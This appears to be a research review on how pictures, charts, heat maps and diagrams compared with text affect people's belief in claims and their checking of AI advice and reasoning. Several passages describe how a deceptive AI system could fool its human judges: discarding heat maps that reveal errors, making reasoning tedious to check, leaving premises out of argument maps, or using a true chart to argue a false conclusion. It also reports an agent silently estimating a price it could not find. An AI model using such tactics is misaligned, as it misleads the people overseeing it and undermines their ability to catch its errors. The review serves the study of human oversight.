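In Newman, Garry and colleagues, in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, one of eight experiments used only false claims.

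In one study, 65 students rated how true each claim seemed on a nine-point scale. Their average rating was 5.25 with a related photograph and 5.06 without one. In the experiments that mixed true and false claims, photographs made people more inclined to accept claims of both kinds, and had no consistent effect on how well people told true claims from false ones.

King-Nyberg (2025), in *The Photo-Truthiness Effect*, puts the typical size of the effect at about a fifth of a standard deviation, but warns that it may be smaller because studies that failed to find it may have gone unpublished. In one of the thesis's six experiments, 202 students accepted 66 per cent of claims with a photograph and 63 per cent of claims without one. The next experiment, with 275 students, found no significant effect. Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, also failed to find the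 effect, either immediately or after 48 hours.

Repeating a claim in words had a much larger effect. In the experiment with 202 students, those who had read all the claims shortly before judging them accepted 73 per cent, compared with 56 per cent among those reading them for the first time. This large increase disappeared when King-Nyberg showed another group only the photographs beforehand, so the repeated sentences seem to have caused it. An AI system could apparently do more to make a false trivia claim feel true by stating it twice than by illustrating it.

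### Why some effects appear and others vanish

The effect of a photograph depends heavily on whether the same person sees claims both with and without pictures. Newman and colleagues tested both conditions. The table shows how far a photograph shifted people's threshold for answering "true", in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people accepted claims more readily.

| What each person saw | Related photograph | Unrelated photograph |
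|---|---|---|
| Related photographs, unrelated photographs and plain claims | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| One kind of photograph and plain claims | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Only one kind of photograph, or only plain claims | −0.02 | −0.06 |

A shift of 0.16 would raise the acceptance of false claims from 50 to about 56 per cent. But when separate groups saw the claims with and without photographs, neither kind of photograph had a clear effect. The confidence interval for related photographs ran from −0.11 to 0.07, so an effect as large as 0.16 is unlikely. Newman and colleagues think that people take ease as a sign of truth only when a claim feels easier to process than they expected, and that seeing claims without photographs sets that expectation.

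This may also explain part of the confusion over brain scans. In McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, each student saw several kinds of picture, but Michael and colleagues repeated the third, in which separate groups read the article with and without the image. According to a KNKX commentary (2013), Schweitzer and colleagues did find that readers gave higher ratings to an article with a brain image, but only if they had already seen a version without one.

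A picture's effect also depends on what people know. Photographs had their clearest effects on difficult claims and unfamiliar names, where people could do little more than guess. King-Nyberg also found some evidence that photographs influenced quick judgments more than slow ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that a brain scan may fail to persuade for a different reason, because someone who does not know where the frontal lobes are may get no more from it than from an ink blot.

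A manager who spends an hour on one answer about appointment reminders is therefore unlikely to accept it because of a stock photograph of a clinic. A person who rates hundreds of short answers on unfamiliar subjects, some of them illustrated, is much more like the participants who showed the effect. The choice of picture also matters. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) tested claims that one commodity would rise in price more than another. A photograph of the first commodity made people more likely to accept the claim, and a photograph of the second made them less likely to. An AI system that chose its pictures might therefore produce a larger effect than the averages suggest, though nobody in these studies tried to maximise it.

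### Pictures that seem to supply evidence

A realistic image of a burning landmark appears to show that the landmark burned, whereas a photograph of a bowl of nuts doesn't appear to show how nuts evolved. AI systems can now make such realistic images on request. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 people 20 false headlines with AI-generated images and 20 true headlines with real photographs. People believed a false headline more when they thought its image looked realistic and gave strong evidence for it. On scales from 0 to 10, belief was 0.36 points higher for each extra point of realism and 0.29 points higher for each extra point of evidence strength.

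These figures do not prove that the images caused the belief. An image of an ordinary scene may look realistic, and a headline about an ordinary event may be believable even without a picture. Guo and colleagues had no group that read the headlines alone, so they could not measure what the images added. They found that people who had rated the images beforehand believed the false headlines slightly less than a separate group who had not (4.14 against 4.41), while belief in the true headlines hardly differed. Close attention to the images may therefore have helped people tell true headlines from false ones, rather than making them suspicious of everything. By contrast, *Misinformed by images*, a 2024 review, warns that worries about deepfakes may reduce trust in all images, which would make images less informative as well as less misleading.

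Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared political videos with text versions of the same messages and found that video was only slightly better at changing people's views. But people were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video. The second result is more worrying for a judge who has to decide whether something happened.

### Charts, tables and people's existing views

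Unlike all these pictures, a chart that presents data can give people a good reason to change their minds. Markant, Rogha and colleagues (2023), in *When do data visualizations persuade?*, summarise a 2014 experiment by Pandey and colleagues in which charts changed attitudes more than tables did, but only among people who did not already hold strong views on the subject. Markant and colleagues also cite another team's finding that stories told with data graphics changed attitudes more than text-based messages did.

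Markant and colleagues' own experiment tested whether charts change people's beliefs and attitudes, but it had no text version for comparison. They asked 331 people about COVID-19 vaccination and labour union membership. Before and after seeing each of six scatterplots on a topic, participants adjusted a line to show how strongly they thought two quantities were related, such as vaccination rates and death rates. Participants also reported how strongly they supported or opposed vaccination and union membership in general.

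People's estimates generally moved towards the data. Those with strong attitudes moved less when the data contradicted their expectations, and opponents of vaccination remained furthest from the true figures on most of the vaccination charts. General attitudes did not change on either topic. When the charts also showed statistical uncertainty, people with strong attitudes seemed to move even less, perhaps because the range of possible lines gave them a reason to discount the main one. Markant and colleagues treat this result as tentative because statistical models that left out this effect fitted the data about as well.

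Strong views protect a judge from misleading charts only by making the judge resist accurate ones too. On most specialised questions, a judge will have no strong view. Pandey and colleagues found that charts had an advantage over tables in such cases, so an accurate chart can help most there and a misleading one can probably do the most harm.

Slanted words may be easier to recognise than a slanted choice of data. Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst (2024), in *The Role of Text in Visualizations*, showed people charts of a close contest between two parties, with text that favoured one side. The text had little effect on which party people expected to win, but it did affect how biased they thought the chart's author was. A caption can make a mathematical picture more convincing, but a partisan caption may make the judge suspicious. A system could try to avoid suspicion by keeping its wording neutral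 and relying on the chart.

### When being more persuasive is a good thing

A chart may persuade more people than a table because it explains the evidence better. Suppose a drug works, and in a trial 40 of 100 untreated patients are still ill after a week, compared with 20 of 100 treated patients. If the chart persuades more judges because it makes the halving easier to notice, it has only led more of them to the right answer.

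To test whether the chart is also more exploitable, an experimenter would have to add a drug that does not work. If 40 untreated and 39 treated patients in its trial are still ill, the nearly equal bars may lead fewer judges to accept the drug than a table would. But if more judges accept it with the chart than with the table, the chart increases acceptance whether or not the drug works.

Even a chart that passes this test can suggest a false conclusion, as many of the pandemic charts on Twitter did. One of Markant and colleagues' scatterplots accurately showed that infection rates tended to be higher where more people were vaccinated, and an AI system could use it to argue that vaccines cause infections.

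## AI advice explained by a picture or by a sentence

In several recent experiments, an AI system gave participants advice that was sometimes wrong, and explained it with a picture, sentences or both. Participants then decided whether to follow the advice. Nobody chose the explanations to deceive them, so the results show how often people follow a system's ordinary mistakes.

### Chest X-rays with heat maps or sentences

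Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to look at 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had training in reading such images but were not specialist radiologists. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected the cases so that the advice was right 70 per cent of the time.

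Each participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Participants believed they were using four different AI systems, although the same image classifier produced all the advice. The researchers hoped this belief would stop an opinion formed in one condition from carrying over to the next. They also doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth of participants to keep people trying.

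Three experienced radiologists decided whether each piece of advice was right. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. Wrong advice can come with a partly correct explanation, such as a sentence that accurately describes a shadow at the base of the lung but names the wrong disease as its cause.

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, people who had only the sentences were less accurate than the others, scoring 6.2 percentage points below people with heat maps and 7.3 points below people with both. Being right in these cases required rejecting the advice, so the sentences raised the false acceptance rate by the same amounts. Reading time does not explain the difference, because people spent slightly longer on a case with sentences (42.8 seconds) than with a heat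 map (39.6 seconds).

### Distrust of heat maps

This result may mean that pictures protect people from bad advice, or that people disliked the heat maps and followed advice less often when they saw one. Participants ranked the heat-map system last of the four, slightly behind the one that gave no explanation, and ranked the sentence system first. They also thought the heat-map system was on average 17 per cent less accurate than the sentence system, though the two were equally accurate.

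This distrust lowered scores when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. In those cases, people shown sentences scored 6.6 points higher than people shown heat maps and 5.7 points higher than people shown both. They followed the advice, while the others often rejected it.

Clinicians may not dislike heat maps in general. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations of this type more often improved clinicians' opinions of an AI system, while their effect on decisions was less clear. Perhaps heat maps seem helpful until people can compare them with written explanations.

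A rough calculation suggests that distrust is not the whole explanation. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when it gave sentences, and 63.8 per cent of the time on average when it gave other kinds of explanation. The advice was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so six or seven extra acceptances per 100 wrong answers account for about 2 points of that 3.5-point gap. The other 1.5 points come from the 70 per cent of cases where the advice was right, which means about two extra acceptances per 100 right answers. If the sentences had only made people readier to agree, acceptance of right answers would probably have risen by more than that. However, these differences are small and the estimates are uncertain.

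### When the explanation matches the advice

Better evidence that the pictures helped people tell right advice from wrong comes from cases in which right advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In the study's statistical model, people who saw both a heat map and sentences were right about 84 per cent of the time in these cases. The figure was about 79 per cent with heat maps alone, 77 per cent with no explanation and 76.5 per cent with sentences alone. Only the conditions with a picture improved on bare advice, and heat maps alone did so by less than two points. The benefit of the combination was still significant after a correction for the number of tests, although some of the study's other differences were not.

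Heat maps also seem to have helped because their flaws were easy to see. Among people who correctly rejected the AI's advice, those with heat maps found them more useful when radiologists had rated the maps lower. Sentences showed no such pattern. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians notice the mistake. A clinician can quickly see that a patch of colour is in the wrong part of the chest, but a wrong sentence about the lungs may still sound like a radiologist's report.

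That protection depends on the system producing a poor heat map whenever its advice is wrong. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Kayser and colleagues found that good explanations of wrong advice misled people, and that the quality of the explanation affected accuracy more for pictures than for sentences. In another of their examples, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, gave explanations that the radiologists rated highly, and led more participants to agree.

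A deceptive system would aim for this situation. It could generate many heat maps and discard those that highlighted an implausible place, which would remove the signal that had helped clinicians catch its errors. Sentences can also mislead people in this way. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was comparatively good, people who saw sentences were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. In this experiment, pictures therefore had an advantage over sentences against ordinary mistakes, but that advantage is much less certain when a system selects which explanations to show.

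### Written reasons from large language models

A small specialised model trained on real radiology reports wrote the sentences about X-rays. It imitated how radiologists write, including their hedging, but it was far less capable than a current language model and could not tailor a case to its reader. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research that also found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. Experiments with larger models can test whether the effect persists.

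In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors and the rest recruited online, to read tutors' messages to students and decide whether each was an example of effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits a student's effort, so "good job" would fail. GPT-4 labelled each message, and its labels were right for 16 of the 20 messages in each condition. Some conditions added written reasons, some highlighted the words in the message that met the standard, and one did both.

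The table gives averages over all the participants, calculated from the separate results for tutors and non-tutors.

| What people saw with the message | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 71% | 17% |
| Label and highlighting | 72% | 15% |
| Label and written reasons | 77% | 14% |
| Label, highlighting and written reasons | 78% | 12% |

Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance and significantly reduced the rejection of correct advice. Highlighting had no significant effect on either, and neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy. The rates in the middle column are high partly because these messages were hard, and people who saw no AI label got 53 per cent of them wrong.

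Here the written reasons seem mostly to have made people more willing to agree. Discrimination (d′) calculated from these averages is between 0.35 and 0.44 in all four conditions, a small range for such rough figures. That supports the distrust reading of the X-ray result more than the protective one. But highlighting is a weak test of pictures, because it marks words the reader would have read anyway, and a misplaced highlight is less obvious to a tutor than a misplaced area on a heat map is to a doctor.

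Adding the highlighting to the written reasons did not bring over-reliance back down, whereas adding heat maps to sentences had done so for X-rays. Among the participants recruited online, over-reliance was highest, at 84 per cent, when they saw both the highlighting and the written reasons. Whether a combination helps may depend on whether its two parts can visibly conflict. Highlighted words and a paragraph about the same words will usually match, which gives a person little reason to question either.

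Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested written explanations from a much newer model, GPT-5.1. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. All of them saw the AI's advice, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and half also read its explanations. The explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Participants who read the explanations made more correct decisions overall but showed no sign of being better at spotting errors. None of the explanations were pictures, so the experiment does not show whether a picture would have done better.

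Combining explanations could mislead participants in Mishra and colleagues' experiment. Besides the AI's overall advice, some participants saw two separate verdicts from it, one based on photographs of the car and one on the car's technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, but participants still took agreement as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and of wrong advice from 62.5 to 75.0 per cent. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them barely changed acceptance.

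Both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. A heat map and a sentence that point to the same patch of lung might likewise look like two independent pieces of evidence, but a system that can choose both can make them agree.

### The claim that wrong pictures mislead more

In reviewing earlier work, Chen and colleagues write that misleading visual cues are often more persuasive than errors in text, and that a wrong picture and a wrong text together can doubly mislead people. They cite *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (Morrison, Shin and colleagues, 2023), but that experiment did not compare pictures with text.

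Its 60 participants, recruited online and briefly trained, used satellite images to judge how badly natural disasters had damaged buildings. They also placed a pin where they saw the damage. Other people had written the explanations, which the researchers presented as the work of an AI system. Every participant saw the information in the same order:

1. the satellite images alone
2. the AI's assessment of the damage
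3. marks on the image
4. a short note on each mark
5. a written explanation of the whole assessment

Morrison and colleagues compared four ways of arguing for an assessment, such as giving a cause for the damage or counting the damaged buildings.

When the AI's assessment was right but its marks were in the wrong place, the marks misled several participants who saw causal explanations, and they moved their pins away from the real damage. In another case, the AI's assessment was wrong, and the causal explanations helped people reject it. Their accuracy rose steeply when the written notes appeared. One participant disagreed with the AI's reasoning and took this as confirming their own first assessment. With the other three ways of arguing, accuracy fell as people gave up correct answers to agree with the AI.

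These results suggest that a misplaced mark can send people to the wrong part of an image, and that a bad written reason is sometimes easier to reject than a verdict given without reasons. They cannot show that errors in pictures mislead more than errors in text, because the marks always came before the notes and the two contained different errors. Each result also rests on 15 people and one set of images. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues observe in *Imperfections of XAI* that research has neglected the effect of incorrect explanations, as opposed to incorrect advice, so the comparison between pictures and text may remain untested for some time.

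### Bar charts and experience with AI

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving people the same information in different forms. Participants used data such as grades and unpaid tuition to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion, then made a final choice. The AI was correct for 11 of the 15 students. Its explanation showed how much each fact had weighed in its prediction, using coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

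The analysis covers 283 people, who changed their minds 42.9 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted their first choice. Compared with no explanation, a bar chart multiplied the odds of changing by 4.9 (confidence interval 1.2 to 20.7) and a text explanation by 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7). These estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effects of the two forms differ.

When a participant's first choice was correct and the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most misleading format depended on the participant's experience of AI. People without experience switched to the wrong answer most often with text, 73.3 per cent of the time. Experienced people switched most often with bar charts, 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent with text.

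Text did little to help the inexperienced group tell right suggestions from wrong ones, because they switched to right suggestions 76.7 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than to wrong ones. Experienced people with bar charts switched to right suggestions 53.0 per cent of the time, less often than to wrong ones.

Spillner and colleagues did not test whether the differences between forms in these small groups could be due to chance. They did find statistical support for the idea that experience with AI weakened the influence of text, but that result combined right and wrong suggestions. The finding that bar charts mislead experienced users has no comparable support. It is worth testing again, because experienced users may have learned to distrust fluent text but not charts.

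Participants may also have been responding to something other than the content of the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of those who saw it did not follow it. This was the easiest case, and the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already chosen, so participants had little reason to read on. But they also spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8 per cent of all cases. The look of an explanation may therefore influence hurried judges more than its content does.

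### The results side by side

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease with a conversational AI that explained itself in a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but the doctors made so few errors that even a large difference could have gone unnoticed. They were right 97.5 per cent of the time with a more reliable version of the AI and 95.5 per cent with a less reliable one, making about 31 errors in 880 diagnoses. They trusted highlighted text most and preferred it, although the researchers had expected them to trust it least.

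| Experiment | Task | Kind of picture | Users | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Findings in chest X-rays | Heat map | Doctors and medical students, not radiologists | Sentences alone led people to follow wrong advice more often than heat maps or both together |
| Chen and colleagues | Quality of tutors' praise | Highlighted words | Trained tutors and people recruited online | Written reasons increased over-reliance; highlighting had no significant effect |
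| Spillner and colleagues | Students likely to drop out | Bar chart or highlighted data | People recruited online | Text misled those without AI experience most, and bar charts misled those with it most (descriptive only) |
| Chu and colleagues | Diagnosis of lung disease | Decision tree or flowchart | General practitioners | No significant difference in accuracy, with very few errors |
| Morrison and colleagues | Building damage | Marks on satellite images | People recruited online, briefly trained | Wrong marks misled some people, but no test of pictures against text |
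| Mishra and colleagues | Used-car prices | None used as an explanation | Used-car buyers, not dealers | Sentences increased agreement with no sign of better error detection |

Text made people more willing to follow advice in most of these experiments, and nothing about more recent language models suggests that this effect is going away. The evidence that pictures do less harm comes mainly from heat maps and highlighting, which mark the material the person is judging. A doctor who sees colour over the wrong part of an X-ray has a reason to doubt the advice. A bar chart of the factors that weighed most in a prediction about a student gives no such reason, because it describes the system's calculation and doesn't help a person judge how the student will do. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps to the extent that a person can use it to check the answer.

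The effect of expertise is less consistent. In the tutoring experiment, trained tutors followed wrong advice less often than other participants but rejected right advice more often, and they were less accurate overall because the AI was usually right. With written reasons alone, the two groups did not differ significantly on either measure. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students and qualified radiographers also had similar accuracy. Experience with AI, which mattered in the drop-out experiment, is distinct from knowledge of the subject.

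If heat maps help because people can see when a map is wrong, they should help less when the judge cannot read an X-ray, and less still when the system shows only its most plausible maps. An experimenter could test both predictions by giving radiologists and laypeople the same wrong diagnoses, with the heat maps and sentences that had most often persuaded earlier participants.

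## AI reasoning laid out as a path, a graph or a paragraph

A heat map can show a doctor where an AI system found its evidence, but not how the diagnosis follows from that evidence. On some problems, a system can show all its reasoning as a route through a maze, a graph of steps or a paragraph, and the judge can look for a mistake in it. If mistakes are easier to find in a drawing, judges should accept fewer wrong answers when the reasoning is drawn than when it is written.

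### Whether checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People can accept an AI system's answer with almost no effort, or they can solve the problem themselves or check the explanation. They weigh the extra effort, often without realising it, against what they would gain by being right. Explanations had seldom reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect this was because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In one case, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient, so anyone who doubted the list had to guess those figures too.

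Suppose an AI is wrong on one question in five and a right answer earns 50 cents. Someone who checks every answer and corrects every error earns 10 cents more per question, on average, than someone who always accepts. Checking is worthwhile if the person would accept less than 10 cents for the effort. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, the gain is a fifth of a cent, and almost no check is worth the trouble. An explanation that makes checking easier can therefore reduce over-reliance without making anyone more skilled or more suspicious. A deceptive system could also protect a wrong answer by making its reasoning tedious to check, with either a long paragraph or a crowded diagram.

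### A drawn route and written directions

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only its answer. Others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and a third group read the route beside the maze as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

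| Maze | Drawn route compared with no explanation | Drawn route compared with written directions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 by 10) | No clear difference in over-reliance | No comparison reported |
| Medium (25 by 25) | No clear difference | Less over-reliance |
| Hard (50 by 50) | Less over-reliance | Less over-reliance |

The written directions did no better than no explanation in mazes of any size. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) explains that following them was as complex as solving the maze. The drawn route added little in easy mazes, because people could find the exit themselves.

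The published estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high with no explanation, and about 5.1 times as high with written directions, as with a drawn route. Someone who would accept half of the wrong exits with no explanation would accept about 15 per cent of them with the route drawn.

This is the clearest result so far in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when the same reasons were given as a picture instead of text. But the task was close to the best possible case for pictures, because a maze is itself a drawing and a list of moves is a very poor way to describe a route. The error was also always visible, as a line drawn through a wall. A picture supporting a wrong answer about a contract or a medical trial may not contain such a visible error.

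In a small follow-up, the part of the route beyond the wall changed from red to blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, though each saw only three wrong exits. But the software can change the colour only if it can locate the error. A dishonest system would not mark its own error, and an independent program that could find the error might as well reject the answer without a judge.

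People also followed wrong advice less often when the reward was higher, in an experiment that paid 114 people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved. The drawn route still reduced over-reliance. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a larger change in an experiment with 450 people, in which a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Much of that increase may have come from the feedback, which judges rarely get on questions whose answers nobody knows.

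Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried the idea on reading questions, with the AI's answer highlighted in a passage of one or five paragraphs. They saw no large effect and stopped early. Many participants had skimmed the passage for key words, so even the longer text was quick to search. The maze results therefore support the cost-benefit account on a task the researchers chose because it let them vary the effort of checking. They are weaker evidence of how often a drawing will make checking easier on other tasks.

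A drawn route is also weaker proof when the claim is that it is the best one. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. Anyone can add up the lengths along a suggested path, but to show that it is not the shortest, they have to find a shorter one. Explanations still seem to help. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews such research, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, and complete solutions reduced it further.

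### School mathematics in four formats

A word problem has no map on which the reasoning could be drawn, so it is a fairer test of whether layout helps. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked university students to judge ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems and to name the faulty step in any they rejected. Each student saw one of four formats. The first was plain text. The second split the text into steps that students moved through with buttons, and gave each quantity its own colour. The third resembled computer code. The fourth was a graph with quantities in boxes, arrows showing the operations that connected them, and some text underneath.

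One problem asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The sides are 60 and 120 inches, or 5 and 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. Suppose a solution converts 60 inches to 6 feet and gets 60 square feet. In the graph, an arrow runs from "60 inches" to "6 feet", and a student can check that conversion without keeping the rest of the solution in mind. In a paragraph, the student first has to find the conversion among the other sentences.

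| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The results cover 125 students. All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the differences in time could be due to chance. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, faulty steps and time, which is unlikely to be right for all three. However, the separate comparisons with plain text support both accuracy results.

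The first column is a poor measure of how well students could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Nine of every ten solutions were incorrect, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90 per cent, higher than the average in any format. A format that only made students more inclined to reject solutions would therefore have looked like an improvement. Each student also saw just one correct solution, which gives about 31 judgements of correct solutions per format, too few to show whether the graph led students to reject correct work.

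Finding the faulty step is a stronger measure because students cannot do it through suspicion alone. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so a student who picked one at random would be right at most a quarter of the time. Students failed to find the faulty step in 33.9 per cent of cases with plain text and 14.8 per cent with the graph. Something about the graph format clearly helped them locate errors.

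Features other than the graph may explain the gain in finding faulty steps. The interactive text had no diagram, yet it accounts for about two-thirds of that gain, and the three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another. All three had coloured quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons, which the plain text lacked. Testing a graph without these features, or comparing the graph with the interactive text in a larger study, would show how much the graph adds.

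Colour alone is an unlikely explanation. In *HoT* (2025), people judged AI answers shown either as ordinary step-by-step text or with key facts highlighted in the question and the answer. Highlighting cut their judging time by nearly a quarter and raised their accuracy on right answers from 78.8 to 84.5 per cent, but lowered it on wrong answers to 54.8 per cent. The highlights made people more willing to believe an answer, which would have hurt them in an experiment where nearly every solution was wrong. The buttons and the division into separate steps are more likely explanations, and a writer can add both to text without drawing anything.

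The students also had an easier job than most judges of AI systems will have. They were undergraduates checking problems meant for children, and the errors came from a fixed list of nine types, such as a wrong operation, a miscount or a missing step. Nobody had picked the errors that earlier students tended to overlook. Rewarding a system for fooling its judges would favor those errors, which might differ between formats.

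### Graphs of longer reasoning

An argument map, such as the diagram Buhl and colleagues drew for their safety case, puts each claim in a box and draws lines to the claims that support it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that makes a similar diagram from the long reasoning AI models write before they answer. A language model splits the text into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. The tool then checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. It draws the steps as linked circles and marks suspected errors and the steps that depend on them in red.

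One user, a mathematics student with little knowledge of AI, followed the red line back from the final answer of a 97-step calculation to the step where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. Another user examined an answer about the baseball player who drew the most walks for the New York Yankees in 1977. The model had marked a statistic as uncertain but used it as an established fact in later steps. It had also gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but never made the comparison. All of this was in the original text, but a reader would have had to connect sentences that were far apart.

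The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. No group did the same tasks with plain text, so the ratings do not show that the graph improved accuracy. Some users struggled when one step fed into many others, and one complained that with enough crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

The most direct evidence against drawn reasoning comes from a study of AI agents that use a web browser to answer questions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used three designs to show 12 technology workers what an agent had done: a flowchart of its actions, a short written justification with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required followed by the agent's assumptions.

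| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

These percentages are less conclusive than they look. For wrong answers, they correspond to 9, 12 and 15 judgments out of 23, and each design was tested with different questions, so the flowchart may have had the hardest ones. Participants' comments about their mistakes are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's procedure looked sensible, and one explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart displays the procedure more prominently than anything else, but an agent can follow a sensible procedure and still misread a price.

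People could find an error in the mathematics graph itself, because each box held a number and the arrow into it held the operation that should have produced that number. The flowchart's boxes named the agent's actions, but people had to open screenshots to see whether the agent had carried them out properly, and some participants didn't open them all. On the cost-benefit account, the flowchart made it easier to check that the plan was reasonable, but the check that mattered, whether the agent had carried out the plan properly, took as much effort as before.

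### What a tidy layout can leave out

Suppose the system that defends the appointment reminders draws its case as an argument map. Two boxes contain true statements, that the share of missed appointments fell from 12.4 to 12.1 per cent and that the fall came after the reminders began. Arrows run from both to a third box, "The reminders are working". That conclusion also depends on a false premise that the map leaves out, that the rate would not have fallen anyway. An empty box can alert a judge to missing evidence, but this map has no box for the premise, so it looks complete.

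A paragraph can leave out the same premise just as easily. A map might make the gap easier to notice for someone who checks whether the boxes behind each arrow are enough to support the next step. It might also discourage that check, because the connected boxes make the argument look complete. None of these experiments compared the two forms on an argument with a suppressed premise. The closest evidence comes from the school problems, where some of the errors were missing steps, and the four formats did not differ significantly for that type of error. Those problems also state every fact that the solution needs, so a student can check the facts against the boxes, but the hospital manager has no such list.

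The shape of an AI's reasoning may give some clues about whether it is sound. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) turned models' reasoning into trees and used software to find structures associated with errors. These included skipped steps, which make reasoning too sparse, and excessive branching and needless repetition, which make it too elaborate. However, a system can easily produce a neat tree of moderate size to support a false claim.

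The label on a box can also be false. Earlier in their research, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. A flowchart box labelled "Find youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or estimated it. The baseball answer had a similar flaw, which the user caught because ReasonDiag kept a link to every original sentence. If a tidier map had merged those sentences into one box labelled with the player's statistics, the words "I'm not sure" would have been lost.

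A map of every step soon becomes unreadable, so somebody has to decide which steps to merge. The software that draws the map can also leave things out, even when nobody intends to deceive. In earlier research, the method that ReasonDiag uses to link steps found about 90 per cent of the premises, so roughly one in ten would be missing from the drawing. ReasonDiag's error warnings are less reliable. In a test on 13 pieces of reasoning, it flagged about 80 per cent of the faulty sentences on average, but only about 31 per cent of its flags were correct. A judge who investigates a few false alarms may start to ignore the red marks, and one who trusts them will tend to miss the fifth of the errors left unmarked. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of how AI agents report on their own work, cites interviews in which 17 software developers described their oversight as spot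 checks and rules of thumb. People who work that way will depend heavily on whatever the layout makes prominent.

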